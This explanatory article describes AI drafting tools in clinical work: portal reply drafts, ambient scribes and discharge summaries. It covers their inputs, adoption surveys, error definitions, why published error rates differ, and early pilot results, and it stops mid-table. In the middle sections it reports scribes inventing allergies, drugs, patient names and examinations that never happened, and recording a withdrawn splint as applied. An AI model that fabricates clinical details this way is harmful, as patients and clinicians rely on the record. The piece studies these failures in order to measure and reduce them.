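# Language models that draft replies and summaries for clinicians: accuracy, human review and accountability

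## What these systems do in clinical work

Clinicians spend much of their working day writing. They answer patients' messages, write notes on each consultation and, when a patient leaves hospital, summarise the stay for whoever takes over the care. Over the past few years, hospitals and practices have brought in software that drafts these texts for a clinician to correct and approve.

The software uses a large language model, a neural network trained on large quantities of text to predict the next word in a sequence. The model writes whole paragraphs by repeating this prediction many times. Its input, called the prompt, combines standing instructions with material about the patient. Most of that material comes from the electronic health record, the digital system in which clinicians store and share notes, test results and prescriptions. The model has no other information about the patient,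 so a fact missing from the prompt can appear in the draft only by luck.

Three products account for most of what these systems write. A draft reply is a model-written answer to a patient's message, which a clinician edits, sends or discards. An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. A summary condenses a consultation, a hospital stay or a record. The following example shows how they work, using an invented patient who starts a new blood-pressure tablet and begins to feel dizzy.

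### From a portal message to a draft reply

Patients use the patient portal, a website or app where they see their results and exchange messages with their clinicians, to ask questions such as whether to stop taking a tablet. Patients sent an average of 0.99 messages each in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, according to a *JAMA* study of about 8 billion encounters that AJMC (2026) reported. Office visits also rose by 17% over the same years, so the messages did not replace visits.

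In a radiotherapy study described in *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026), clinicians averaged about 3.6 minutes to write a reply to a patient message and nurses about 6.4. Much of this work is unpaid in the United States. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* that the federal Medicare agency's billing codes for messages apply only when a message involves medical decision-making and takes more than five minutes of clinician time within seven days.

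*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how the university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, handled a patient's message in 2024. The hospital used a tool built into its record system by Epic, the largest vendor of such systems in the United States.

1. Software sorted the message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. The dizzy patient's question would fall under medications.
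2. Each category had its own prompt, which contained instructions, the patient's message and selected items from the chart, such as name, age, allergies, medication list and future appointments.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a draft. The hospital set the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it pick the likeliest next word each time, so that the same input gives much the same output.
4. The clinician saw the message and the draft together and chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply. The software offered no way to send the draft to the patient straight away.

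Step 2 passes last week's blood pressure reading to the model only if somebody put that item on the list. Clinicians in Groningen could not see the prompts, which were the same for all 14 specialties in the study.

The prompts also prohibited medical advice because the hospital wanted to avoid being subject to European medical device rules. That restriction is awkward for this message, since the patient wants medical advice. A draft could acknowledge the dizziness and promise a call, but the clinician would have to supply the answer. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspect that the restriction made the drafts less useful.

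The models have changed since then, but the order of steps is similar. WashU IT describes a drafting tool in the Epic record system that Washington University's medical school shares with the hospital group BJC HealthCare. The tool takes a message and the relevant parts of the record, then writes a draft for the clinician. Epic's software can also start from a test result. Memorial Hermann (2026), a Texas health system, uses it to draft plain-language explanations of laboratory and imaging results as the clinician goes through them.

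Some systems use retrieval instead of a fixed list of chart items. Software searches a larger store of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. RadOnc-GPT, the drafting system in the radiotherapy study, pulls patient data from the hospital's general record and specialist radiotherapy databases. Retrieval can also supply examples for the model to imitate. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tested prompts with five such examples in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*

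Seegmiller and colleagues first worked out, with 13 primary care doctors and nurses, what a good reply contains. They arrived at eight themes, including empathy, questions about symptoms, questions about medication, logistics and what to do if things get worse. They then built an agent for each theme. An agent is one model instance with its own role, instructions and inputs within a larger system. Each agent was meant to improve a draft in one respect, and the researchers used the improved drafts to train another model.

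An LLM judge, a language model instructed to find or grade faults in model-written text, graded the results. For each sentence in an expert clinician's reply, it returned either the matching passage in the draft or "NO MATCH". Unmatched expert sentences represent what a clinician would have to add to the draft, and unmatched draft text represents what they would have to delete.

### From a recorded consultation to a note

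Visits generate even more writing than messages do. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) cites an older estimate that clinicians spend nearly two hours on documentation for every hour of direct clinical time. Ambient scribes are meant to reduce that documentation time.

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how a conversation becomes a clinical note in five steps. A microphone captures the conversation, speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript that marks who spoke, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note. The clinician then reviews and approves the draft, and the approved text goes into the record. At Washington University, the microphone is the clinician's own phone, and the patient must give permission first.

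Many notes follow the SOAP format, which has four headings. *Subjective* holds what the patient reports, here dizziness on standing up since starting the tablet. *Objective* holds what the clinician finds, such as blood pressure lying down and standing. *Assessment* is the clinician's judgement, here that the drug is lowering the patient's blood pressure too far. *Plan* is what happens next, perhaps half the dose and another visit in two weeks. The conversation contains all of this, but out of order and mixed with small talk about parking and grandchildren. The model has to choose what belongs in the note and put it under the right heading.

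An ambient scribe works from what the microphone picked up. If the clinician reads the blood pressure cuff in silence, the numbers are not in the transcript. To fill such gaps, some products also use the health record or context that the user types in, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists both as possible inputs. Two scribes recording the same visit may therefore work from different material. A scribe can also use the recording to draft a referral letter, a letter to the patient and a set of clinical codes.

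NHS England tells hospitals and practices to make sure that users review and approve every output before anything further happens to it. Some products automatically delete the audio and transcript, which O'Kane and colleagues consider preferable where appropriate, presumably for privacy. A clinician who gets to the note at the end of the day may then have only memory to check it against.

### From a long record to a hospital-course summary

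When a patient leaves hospital, a clinician has to write a discharge summary, which typically gives the diagnoses, an account of the stay, medications, allergies, test results and plans for follow-up. Often one clinician writes it alone, although a whole team gave the care. The information is spread across admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and results, and about 80% of the data in health records is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. Busy clinicians also copy old passages into the account of the stay, called the hospital course, without editing them. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* describes the result as increasingly long, redundant and inaccurate.

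Epic sells a tool that drafts this section. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, who also worked in Groningen, list its inputs in unusual detail in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026). The prompt contained demographic data, the main problem, the problem list, coded clinical events and certain types of clinical note, each with its author, role, service and date, all in chronological order.

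The model had vital signs, laboratory results, imaging findings, operative details and flowsheets (the running charts that nurses fill in) only where someone had mentioned them in a note. If the dizzy patient's blood sodium came back low on the second day and no one put it in a note, the model would not have that result when it wrote the draft.

This system had no retrieval and no internet access. The model, GPT-4o, could take in 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, enough to cover most hospital stays in a single request. In its prompt, Epic instructed the model to put clinically relevant events first, leave out routine detail and avoid inferences that the notes did not support. The exact wording is Epic's property, and the hospital could not publish it.

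Mehri and colleagues switched off editing for their study to judge the model's raw output. In everyday use, the draft appears in the record as editable text, and clinicians must review and edit it.

### How widely clinicians use them

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked US physicians in January and February which uses of AI they had adopted in their practice. The answers are self-reported, and an AI scribe's output could fall under either of the first two rows.

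| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to portal messages | 9% | 19% |

Chart summaries grew fastest of the four. Epic's version, which condenses a patient's record before a visit, is now used more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. The count is Epic's own, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*.

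In a survey of 598 UK general practitioners by researchers at Queen Mary University of London, 40% said they currently use an AI scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations. Barts Charity's *4 in 10 GPs use AI scribes despite concerns* (2026) quotes the lead researcher, Christina Derksen, who says scribes have spread "largely through informal adoption". An August 2025 survey of 1,003 GPs, *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, found that 14% used one. Use very probably grew between the surveys, but they recruited GPs differently, so the gap between their results is a poor measure of how much.

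Figures for hospitals look higher, partly because they measure something else. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* reports that 62.6% of US hospitals on Epic had adopted a scribe by June 2025, but a hospital counted as an adopter if its parent health system had installed one or was still installing it. Many clinicians with access to a scribe may not use it. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that its health system offered a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025, and that by the end of March, after about ten weeks, 1,223 had tried it and it had contributed to 20.1% of visit notes. At Stanford Health Care, adoption had reached 48% by June 2026, compared with the 30% executives had expected, according to Bruce's *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned* (2026).

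### Drafting, advising and acting

In the uses described so far, the software drafts text and the clinician makes the medical judgements. Software can also advise, by proposing a diagnosis or treatment, or act, by filing a note or ordering a test without anyone's approval. One product can do all three, and it is easy to miss when it moves from drafting to advising.

*Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the UK medical device regulator, the MHRA, gives nine worked examples that help to distinguish administrative software from medical devices. A scribe that summarises a consultation for the clinician to edit, without adding anything that wasn't discussed, is administrative software. So is a tool that drafts a discharge summary from the existing record. The scribe becomes a medical device if it has a button for "generated insights" that suggests diagnoses or treatments,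 even with a disclaimer beside the button.

For the dizzy patient described earlier, a plain summary might read, "Dizzy on standing since starting the tablet, blood pressure drops on standing, dose halved." With insights switched on, the software might add, "Consider anaemia, suggest a blood count," even though nobody in the room mentioned anaemia. The suggestion may be a good one, but it comes from the software and appears in the same document as the clinician's own conclusions.

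The SOAP format makes this even easier. If the clinician ends the visit without naming a cause, the template still has an assessment heading, and any diagnosis the model writes there is new. The MHRA's example on clinical codes offers a workable test. Software is doing clerical work if it matches a code to a condition someone named aloud, but not if it infers the condition from hints.

Many scribes accept free-text instructions, and NHS England warns that a user may unintentionally get output beyond the product's intended use (the purpose, users and setting that the maker states for it). For example, a request to list possible diagnoses would make a scribe function as a medical device. MHRA also treats a scribe that only summarises as a medical device if its maker claims in advertising that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

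MHRA guidance describes a hypothetical scribe that saves its transcript to the record without review, works out which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them. MHRA calls this product an "agent", in the looser sense of software that takes actions by itself.

Epic's own scribe does not go that far, but besides taking notes it suggests orders based on the conversation, according to Epic. A suggested order is close to dictation if the clinician has just said "let's repeat your bloods", but it is advice if nobody has mentioned the test. Corey Miller, a vice president at Epic, told TechTarget that the product is for now "more of a passive scribe" and that the company sees it as "an active assistant throughout the patient visit".

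## What counts as an error, and why error rates disagree

Published hallucination rates for model-written medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. The rates differ partly because the models and tasks differ. But the same model can also have very different rates depending on what researchers count as an error, how strictly they count errors and what they divide the total by.

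### Five kinds of error

Suppose the doctor tells the dizzy patient, "It may well be the tablet. Let's halve the dose, and reception will book you an ECG." The patient has mentioned a penicillin allergy and a blood pressure reading taken at home. A draft note of this visit could go wrong in at least five ways.

| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The note contains something that no source supports | "Denies chest pain", though nobody asked about chest pain |
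| Contradiction | The note conflicts with its source | "Dose doubled" |
| Omission | The note leaves out information that the source established and the reader needs | No mention of the penicillin allergy |
| Hardened uncertainty | The note turns a possibility or a plan into a fact | "ECG done today" |
| Misplaced information | The note puts a true statement where it misleads or where readers won't look for it | The home reading appears under examination findings |

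Fabrications and contradictions are both hallucinations, meaning statements that the source or established knowledge contradicts or does not support. Turning a tentative statement into a definite one usually counts as a hallucination too, but it is easier to miss because the conversation did touch on the fact. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that clinicians also do this. In one public set of clinician-written notes, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

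Whether an omission counts as an error depends on what the reader needs. A good note leaves out most of the conversation, and two careful clinicians may disagree about whether it should include the patient's job.

A note can also match its source and still be wrong. Faithfulness means that the output agrees with its source, and factuality means that it agrees with established knowledge. If the doctor misspeaks and names a dose ten times the usual maximum, a note that records that dose is faithful but not factual. If the model silently wrote the usual dose instead, the note would be factual but not faithful, and the record would no longer show what the patient heard. A reviewer who has only the transcript can check faithfulness but often cannot check factuality.

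How often errors occur and how much they matter are separate questions. Abridge, which makes an AI scribe, grades claims by how well the transcript supports them, from directly supported, through reasonable and questionable inference, to absent from the transcript or contradicted by it. It also grades the severity of unsupported claims as minimal, moderate or major.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. Doctors rated 44% of hallucinations as major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But omissions were about nine times as common, so the study found 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations.

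Severity grades are also less consistent when graders don't share written criteria. Fox and colleagues found that two leading language models grading the same details without such criteria scored 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.66 in a test with a written rubric, but that test used a different pair of models and different details.

### Cases that strain the definitions

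Two of the three commercial scribes that Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested in *One note in three* wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, where no examination was possible. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at that point but could not. The note still included a physical examination section describing the rash.

A description of a rash can be an error in a SOAP note even if it is accurate and came from the patient. Putting the patient's account under the Objective heading reports an examination that didn't happen. A reviewer who checks only whether the transcript mentions a rash will miss this error. Fox and colleagues' severity grader, a language model with a written rubric, rated all 42 findings of this type, which came from ten consultations, as critical.

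In another case, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately withdrew it: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two scribes recorded the splint as treatment given, one of them as "Thumb spica applied".

Fox and colleagues could not place this error in their scheme, whose categories came from published classifications of scribe errors. The clinician did mention the splint, so the scribes had not invented it. The error counts as a contradiction under the definitions above if the reviewer compares the note with the whole exchange instead of searching for a matching phrase. All the examples came from one consultation, so they show that the error can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

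Interpreted visits raise a harder problem because the interpreter's words, which the scribe works from, can themselves be wrong. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues wrote five scenarios in Spanish and English containing 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Three medical students played patient, clinician and interpreter, and the researchers ran the recordings through two commercial scribes. One scribe carried 11 of the 20 errors (55%) into its notes and the other carried 12 (60%).

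In one scenario, the patient said in Spanish that their throat itched, the interpreter translated this as burning, and both notes recorded a burning throat. The notes matched the interpreter's English but not the patient's Spanish, though the recording contained both. The scribes did not follow either language consistently. When the interpreter left out a patient's wheeze, one scribe still recorded it, presumably from the Spanish.

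The two scribes carried over 8 and 10 of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient's words, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 errors in interpreting the clinician's. The scribes may rely more on English, though Rabotin and colleagues could not tell whether the software failed to transcribe the Spanish or transcribed and then discarded it.

A note can also be correct when the patient has been misinformed. One clinician advised two tablets of extra-strength Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes listed six hours, so the researchers recorded no carried-over error. The patient had been told to take 50% more each day than the clinician advised, and a reader could not tell this from the note.

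In another scenario, the interpreter dropped "black stools" from a question, so the patient never said whether they had them. Both notes recorded that the patient denied having them. Rabotin and colleagues counted unsupported denials like this as carried-over interpreter errors. Excluding them would lower the rates to 45% and 55%. Because there were only 20 scripted errors, one or two coding decisions can shift a rate by five or ten percentage points. The study therefore shows that scribes pass on interpreter errors but gives only a rough idea of how often.

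### A count of errors in three commercial scribes

The telephone and splint cases come from a study in which Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. Fifty-seven consultations came from PriMock57, a public dataset of UK primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors. Another 45 were simulated US clinic visits from the ACI-Bench dataset, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40. Scribe A produced two notes per consultation, in different templates, and Scribes B and C produced one each. The exception was one consultation that yielded a note from Scribe C only, so there were 565 notes in total.

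Language models counted the errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 compared every note with its transcript in twelve passes. It looked for one particular kind of error in each of the first eleven passes and for any other errors in the last. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to move to the next stage.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately reviewed each remaining candidate using the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if rejection was at all defensible. GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. This panel upheld 618 candidates, about one in ten.

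Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one verified error. Different passes often caught the same error, and Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. Reporting the share of notes with at least one error avoids that double counting.

The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medication. One note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen the patient took for menstrual cramps. Another halved a paracetamol dose. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that entry might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

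Errors appeared in 21.3% of Scribe A's notes, 40.4% of B's and 42.3% of C's. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the scribes because A received written transcripts, while B and C worked from replayed audio.

#### What a patient record would have prevented

None of the scribes had access to a patient record, and some of their errors may be due more to that than to the software. A scribe connected to a record would normally have the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. In 93 findings, the scribe had made up the patient's name or sex. When one patient's name was inaudible, the scribe used "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. In another 44 findings, the scribe had converted relative times, such as "yesterday", into calendar dates.

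Fox and colleagues therefore recalculated the rate without these 137 findings, keeping all 565 notes in the denominator. Of the 177 affected notes, 37 had no other errors, which left 140 notes with an error, or 24.8%. Removing only the invented identities gives a rate of 27.3%.

The lower figure still does not estimate how a scribe connected to the patient record would perform. The record could also prevent other errors, for instance by supplying the correct spelling of a drug, or introduce new ones if its medication list were out of date. The scribes' tendency to fill gaps with specific invented details, where a blank would have been safer, does carry over to real use.

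#### How far to trust the count

Because models both found and judged the errors, two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidates the panel had upheld. A physician co-author agreed with 20 of 21 verified errors. A clinician not otherwise involved in the study agreed with all 12 in a separate sample.

The samples also contained 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors too. It may be that the panel rejects many real errors, or that clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error and asked whether it is real. The samples contained no deliberately false candidates, so the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. The checks still give some reassurance that most of the published errors are real, although clinicians formally assessed only 33 of the 618.

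The count probably misses errors. Nobody reviewed the 7,780 candidates that Claude Opus 5 discarded as unimportant, and any error it never proposed could not be counted. The error rate also varied with the consultations used, from 43.4% of notes on PriMock57 to 13.5% on ten consultations that one author wrote without knowing which errors the researchers were looking for. All the consultations were in English and came from primary or outpatient care, and none involved a real patient. The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, though they used none of its commercial products to produce the results.

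### How the review standard changes the rate

A review standard is the rule a human or machine reviewer uses to decide what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues measured the effect of their review standard by having Claude Opus 5 re-review 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 candidate errors. They changed only the instruction, keeping the model, evidence and settings the same.

The original, strict instruction told the model to be "a hard skeptic" and to reject any candidate error that was only a paraphrase, a normal documentation habit, a justified clinical inference or a clinically unimportant point. The model also had to reject any candidate it was unsure about. The lenient instruction asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want the candidate corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

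| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Claude Opus 5 upheld 121 candidate errors under the strict instruction and 1,023 under the lenient one, including all of the first 121. Depending on the instruction, researchers could therefore report that about a quarter of the same notes contain errors or that nearly all do.

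The choice of model mattered less, but using GPT-5.5 as the only reviewer still doubled the share of notes with an error under the strict instruction. Adding it as a second reviewer with a tiebreak barely changed the result.

The strict instruction finds errors that are hard to excuse, and the lenient one finds everything somebody might want to fix. Neither gives the true error rate, though the clinicians' verdicts on those 13 rejected candidates suggest their own standard is closer to the lenient one. A hospital might reasonably start with the strict count when deciding whether a scribe is dangerous, but the lenient count is more useful for estimating how much editing its doctors will have to do.

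The standard also affects which types of error look common. Under a lenient instruction, Claude Opus 5 upheld 88.5% of candidate errors involving text under the wrong heading, while the strict panel upheld 4.3%. Most people would move a misplaced sentence, but it is easy to argue that leaving it there does no harm.

This may help explain why Fox and colleagues found that omissions made up 23.1% of errors, while three earlier audits, by Biro, Anderson and Kernberg with their colleagues, found between 54% and 86%. The panel in Fox's study upheld 24.6% of candidate fabrications but only 6.1% of candidate omissions. A reviewer can check the transcript for an invented drug, whereas deciding that a missing detail belonged in the note takes judgement.

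The panel also counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. In a separate model review of 40 rejected omissions, this rule accounted for ten. An allergy mentioned only in the patient's history would count as recorded, although a prescriber who checks only the allergy line would miss it. These choices lower the omission count, even apart from LLM judges' poor detection of missing information.

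#### When is an inference an error?

A patient describes feeling faint on standing, and the note says "postural hypotension", the medical term for a fall in blood pressure on standing. A literal reviewer would call this a hallucination because nobody used that phrase, but many doctors would consider the note decent.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a preprint from a clinical documentation vendor's research group, argues that literal checking wrongly flags clinical reasoning as fabrication. Fox and colleagues report that the flagged rate on the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers treated clinically reasonable inferences as supported. The vendor has an obvious interest in the lower number, but the concern about literal checking is fair.

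Human reviewers can also mark correct statements as errors. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) describes a clinician-written note in which reviewers marked several conditions as incorrect because the patient had not stated them. A senior clinician rechecked the note and found nothing wrong. The doctor who saw the patient had inferred the conditions.

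That defence works less well for a scribe. In Moramarco and colleagues' example, a doctor had made the inference and could answer for it. When a scribe infers a condition, the software has moved from drafting to advising, and the note may attribute to the clinician a conclusion that the clinician never reached. Recording inferences separately, as Abridge does, seems better than counting them all as hallucinations or accepting the reasonable ones without comment.

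### Errors per sentence and errors per note

The lowest figure in the range at the start of this section, 1.47%, comes from Asgari and colleagues. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations in each, producing 450 notes. Most of the experiments tested different prompts and workflows for GPT-4. Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported each sentence of every note, then whether the note left out relevant information from the transcript. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

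The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). These percentages have different denominators, so adding or subtracting them would make no sense.

Clinicians sign whole notes, and per note the picture looks quite different. The average note had about 29 sentences. If every sentence had the same 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance that a note contained at least one would be

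1 − (1 − 0.0147)^28.9 ≈ 0.35, or about 35%.

The independence assumption is almost certainly false. One experiment, in which the model broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in 25 notes. Without that experiment, and assuming its notes were of average length, the same calculation gives about 28%. Hallucinations probably also cluster within notes, for example where the recording was hard to follow, which would further lower the share of notes containing at least one. That share cannot exceed 42%, because 191 hallucinated sentences can appear in at most 191 of the 450 notes.

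The study found an average of about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note, even though its omission rate was only 3.45%.

The per-note estimate of 28% to 35% for Asgari and colleagues' study is close to Fox and colleagues' 31.3% mostly by coincidence. The Asgari figure covers only hallucinations, in notes from an older model, and human reviewers counted them under a different standard.

Comparing error rates can still be useful when they share a denominator. Taylor and colleagues, whose pilot Fox and colleagues cite, had physicians review their own scribe-drafted notes and found accidental omissions in 18% of them. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, which is fairly close. The studies would look far apart if the 18% were compared instead with the share of Fox and colleagues' errors that were omissions, 23.1%.

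An error rate also applies only to a particular set-up of the software. In Asgari and colleagues' study, successive changes to one family of prompts reduced major omissions from 61 to none across 25 notes, with the same underlying model. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a scribe company that used the experiments to improve its product. A product's error rate may rise or fall when its vendor rewrites the prompt, even if the product's name stays the same.

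### How accurate are clinicians' own notes?

Clinicians make the same kinds of mistake. In Moramarco and colleagues' study, five GPs listened to the 57 PriMock57 consultations and corrected five notes for each, without knowing that the consulting doctor had written one of the five. The consulting doctors' notes averaged 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions each. One doctor wrote that the patient's wife and children all had vomiting, when only one child did.

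The machine-written notes did worse, with 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions. But they came from BART, a much older and smaller type of model than current AI scribes use, so the gap is weak evidence of how those scribes perform.

The GPs often disagreed about what was wrong. Their agreement on the number of omissions was 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0.67 is the usual minimum for drawing tentative conclusions. Some doctors write down everything, while others record only what they think matters, and each group sees errors in the other's notes. As a partial remedy, *Consultation Checklists* (2022) proposes that one clinician prepare a checklist of the consultation for all the evaluators to use as a common reference.

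Stricter counting gives clinicians much higher error rates. Fox and colleagues compared each clinician-written reference note in the two public datasets with its transcript. All 53 usable PriMock57 notes and all 45 ACI-Bench notes contained at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note, respectively. Missing facts made up 56% of the PriMock57 discrepancies of all grades.

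The two studies drew on largely the same PriMock57 notes. The GPs found about five errors per note, and the later audit found more than ten, even though it counted only material errors. Part of the gap may arise because the 2022 models wrote only the Subjective part of a note and the GPs may have concentrated on that part. Still, neither number should be quoted as the human error rate.

These discrepancies also cause problems for research, because many studies score scribes against such notes. If the clinician forgot to write down an allergy, a scribe that correctly records it can lose marks, while one that omits it can get a perfect score.

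#### What a fair comparison needs

Asgari and colleagues report that their best prompts produced fewer errors than clinicians. With one of those prompts, the model made one major hallucination and ten major omissions across 25 notes. They compare these counts with the 2022 figures of roughly one error and four omissions per clinician-written note, but the 2022 figures include minor errors. When minor omissions are counted too, the model left out 84 items, or 3.4 per note, which is close to the GPs' 3.9. With their other leading prompt, it left out only 2.2 per note, though different reviewers had judged the two sets of notes.

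In the same study, clinicians also wrote notes from the same kind of transcript, and reviewers applied the same framework to them. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's. This is a better, more direct comparison, but writing from a transcript is an odd task for a doctor, who would normally have met the patient.

A fair test compares both notes from each consultation against an answer key built from the recording, so that neither note serves as the key. Reviewers shouldn't know who wrote which note, and they should apply the same standard and severity scale to both. They also need to know what the clinician observed but didn't say aloud, because a reviewer with only the transcript would mark those observations as fabrications.

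Fox and colleagues did not include clinician-written notes in their count, so it cannot show whether AI scribes make more errors than doctors. They cite two studies that compare both on the same encounters. Palm and colleagues, who all had ties to the vendor under evaluation, used a single yes-or-no rating and found hallucinations in 31% of scribe notes and 20% of physician notes. Reddy and colleagues compared eleven AI scribes with eighteen human note-takers on five standard cases, and blinded raters scored the AI scribes lower on every aspect of note quality. However, these quality scores are not error counts, and five standard cases are very different from work in a busy clinic.

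The notes being compared must also be at the same stage. A scribe's output is a draft for a clinician to correct, while a clinician's own note is usually the finished version. Comparing the two directly shows how well the software writes. To learn whether patients end up with a more accurate record, researchers would have to compare signed notes of both kinds, written and checked in the time clinicians actually have.

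## How drafts, notes and summaries perform in use

An accurate drafting tool may not save any time, and reducing clinicians' fatigue does not necessarily improve patients' health. Most studies of these tools in use have measured how often clinicians use the drafts, how long they spend writing and how they feel about their work. Fewer have checked the text for errors, and hardly any have tracked patient outcomes.

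### The first tests of draft replies

In an early experiment, published in 2024, Chen and colleagues wrote 100 messages from imaginary cancer patients, gave each patient a simulated record and had GPT-4 draft replies. Radiation oncologists then assessed the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 7% of them posed a risk of severe harm or death. This risk applies if a clinician sends the draft unedited, so the figure indicates how important review is. The experiment involved no real patients, so it provides little evidence about the replies patients received.

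Hu and colleagues found 23 studies of draft replies, all American and published between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen took place outside clinical work, using old or invented messages. The other seven tested drafts in a live record system, but all of them used GPT-4 inside Epic, so the early evidence from real use covers only one model in one vendor's product.

Reviewers in these studies often rated the information in the drafts as highly as that in clinicians' own writing, and the drafts' tone as more empathetic. Clinicians with access to the drafts still ignored most of them. The table shows four of the live pilots, published in 2024 by teams led by Afshar, English, Garcia and Tai-Seale.

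| Pilot | Who had access | Share of drafts used | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afshar | 27 physicians, later 44 clinicians including 17 nurses | 17.5%, later 35.8% | Not measured |
| English | 119 physicians, nurses and other staff | 12% | Not measured |
| Garcia | 162 clinicians | 20% | No change in reading or writing time |
| Tai-Seale | 52 physicians, with 70 others for comparison | Not reported | Longer reading time, no change in reply time |

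In Afshar's pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Rewriting the prompts reduced the number of thumbs-down ratings but didn't increase use. Use doubled only in the later period, after the nurses joined. Nurses may find the drafts more useful, perhaps because nurses answer more routine questions. In English's pilot, too, nurses were more likely than physicians to recommend the tool, and more than 90% of them believed it improved efficiency.

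Tai-Seale's pilot has the best design of the four because physicians were randomly assigned to get the drafts immediately or later. Physicians with access spent longer reading and sent longer replies, which took them as long to write as before. The extra reading time makes sense, since they had a draft to read as well as the patient's message.

In Garcia's pilot, clinicians' scores for task load and work exhaustion fell significantly, although the logged times stayed the same. In a pilot by Yan and colleagues, 72% of the clinicians surveyed thought the drafts could reduce their mental effort, but only 41% thought they could reduce time in the inbox. Correcting a mediocre reply may be easier than writing one from scratch, even if both take the same time. But these clinicians knew they were trying a new tool, and a survey cannot show whether their answers reflect less strain or enthusiasm for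 the tool.

In studies of patients, researchers mostly asked laypeople what they thought of sample replies. Cavalier and colleagues showed three hypothetical exchanges to 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee. They preferred replies written by GPT-3.5 and lightly edited by physicians to replies that physicians wrote alone. Their satisfaction dropped slightly when the researchers disclosed that AI was involved, but they still wanted to be told. These studies did not measure whether patients followed the advice or got better.

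### How much of the draft clinicians keep

Uptake was much higher at the Groningen hospital mentioned earlier. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians there sent 919 replies and started from GPT-4's draft for 58% of them. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues compared each draft with the message the clinician sent.

In more than half of the replies that began with a draft, less than 10% of the wording matched it. Some clinicians may have clicked the wrong button, and others presumably read the draft, disliked it and started again. Clinicians made real use of the draft in only 227 replies, about a quarter of all those sent, and in those they changed about 18% of the words.

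The hospital's logs also show where the time went.

| | Blank reply | Draft largely kept |
|---|---|---|
| From opening the message to starting the reply | 34 seconds | 53 seconds |
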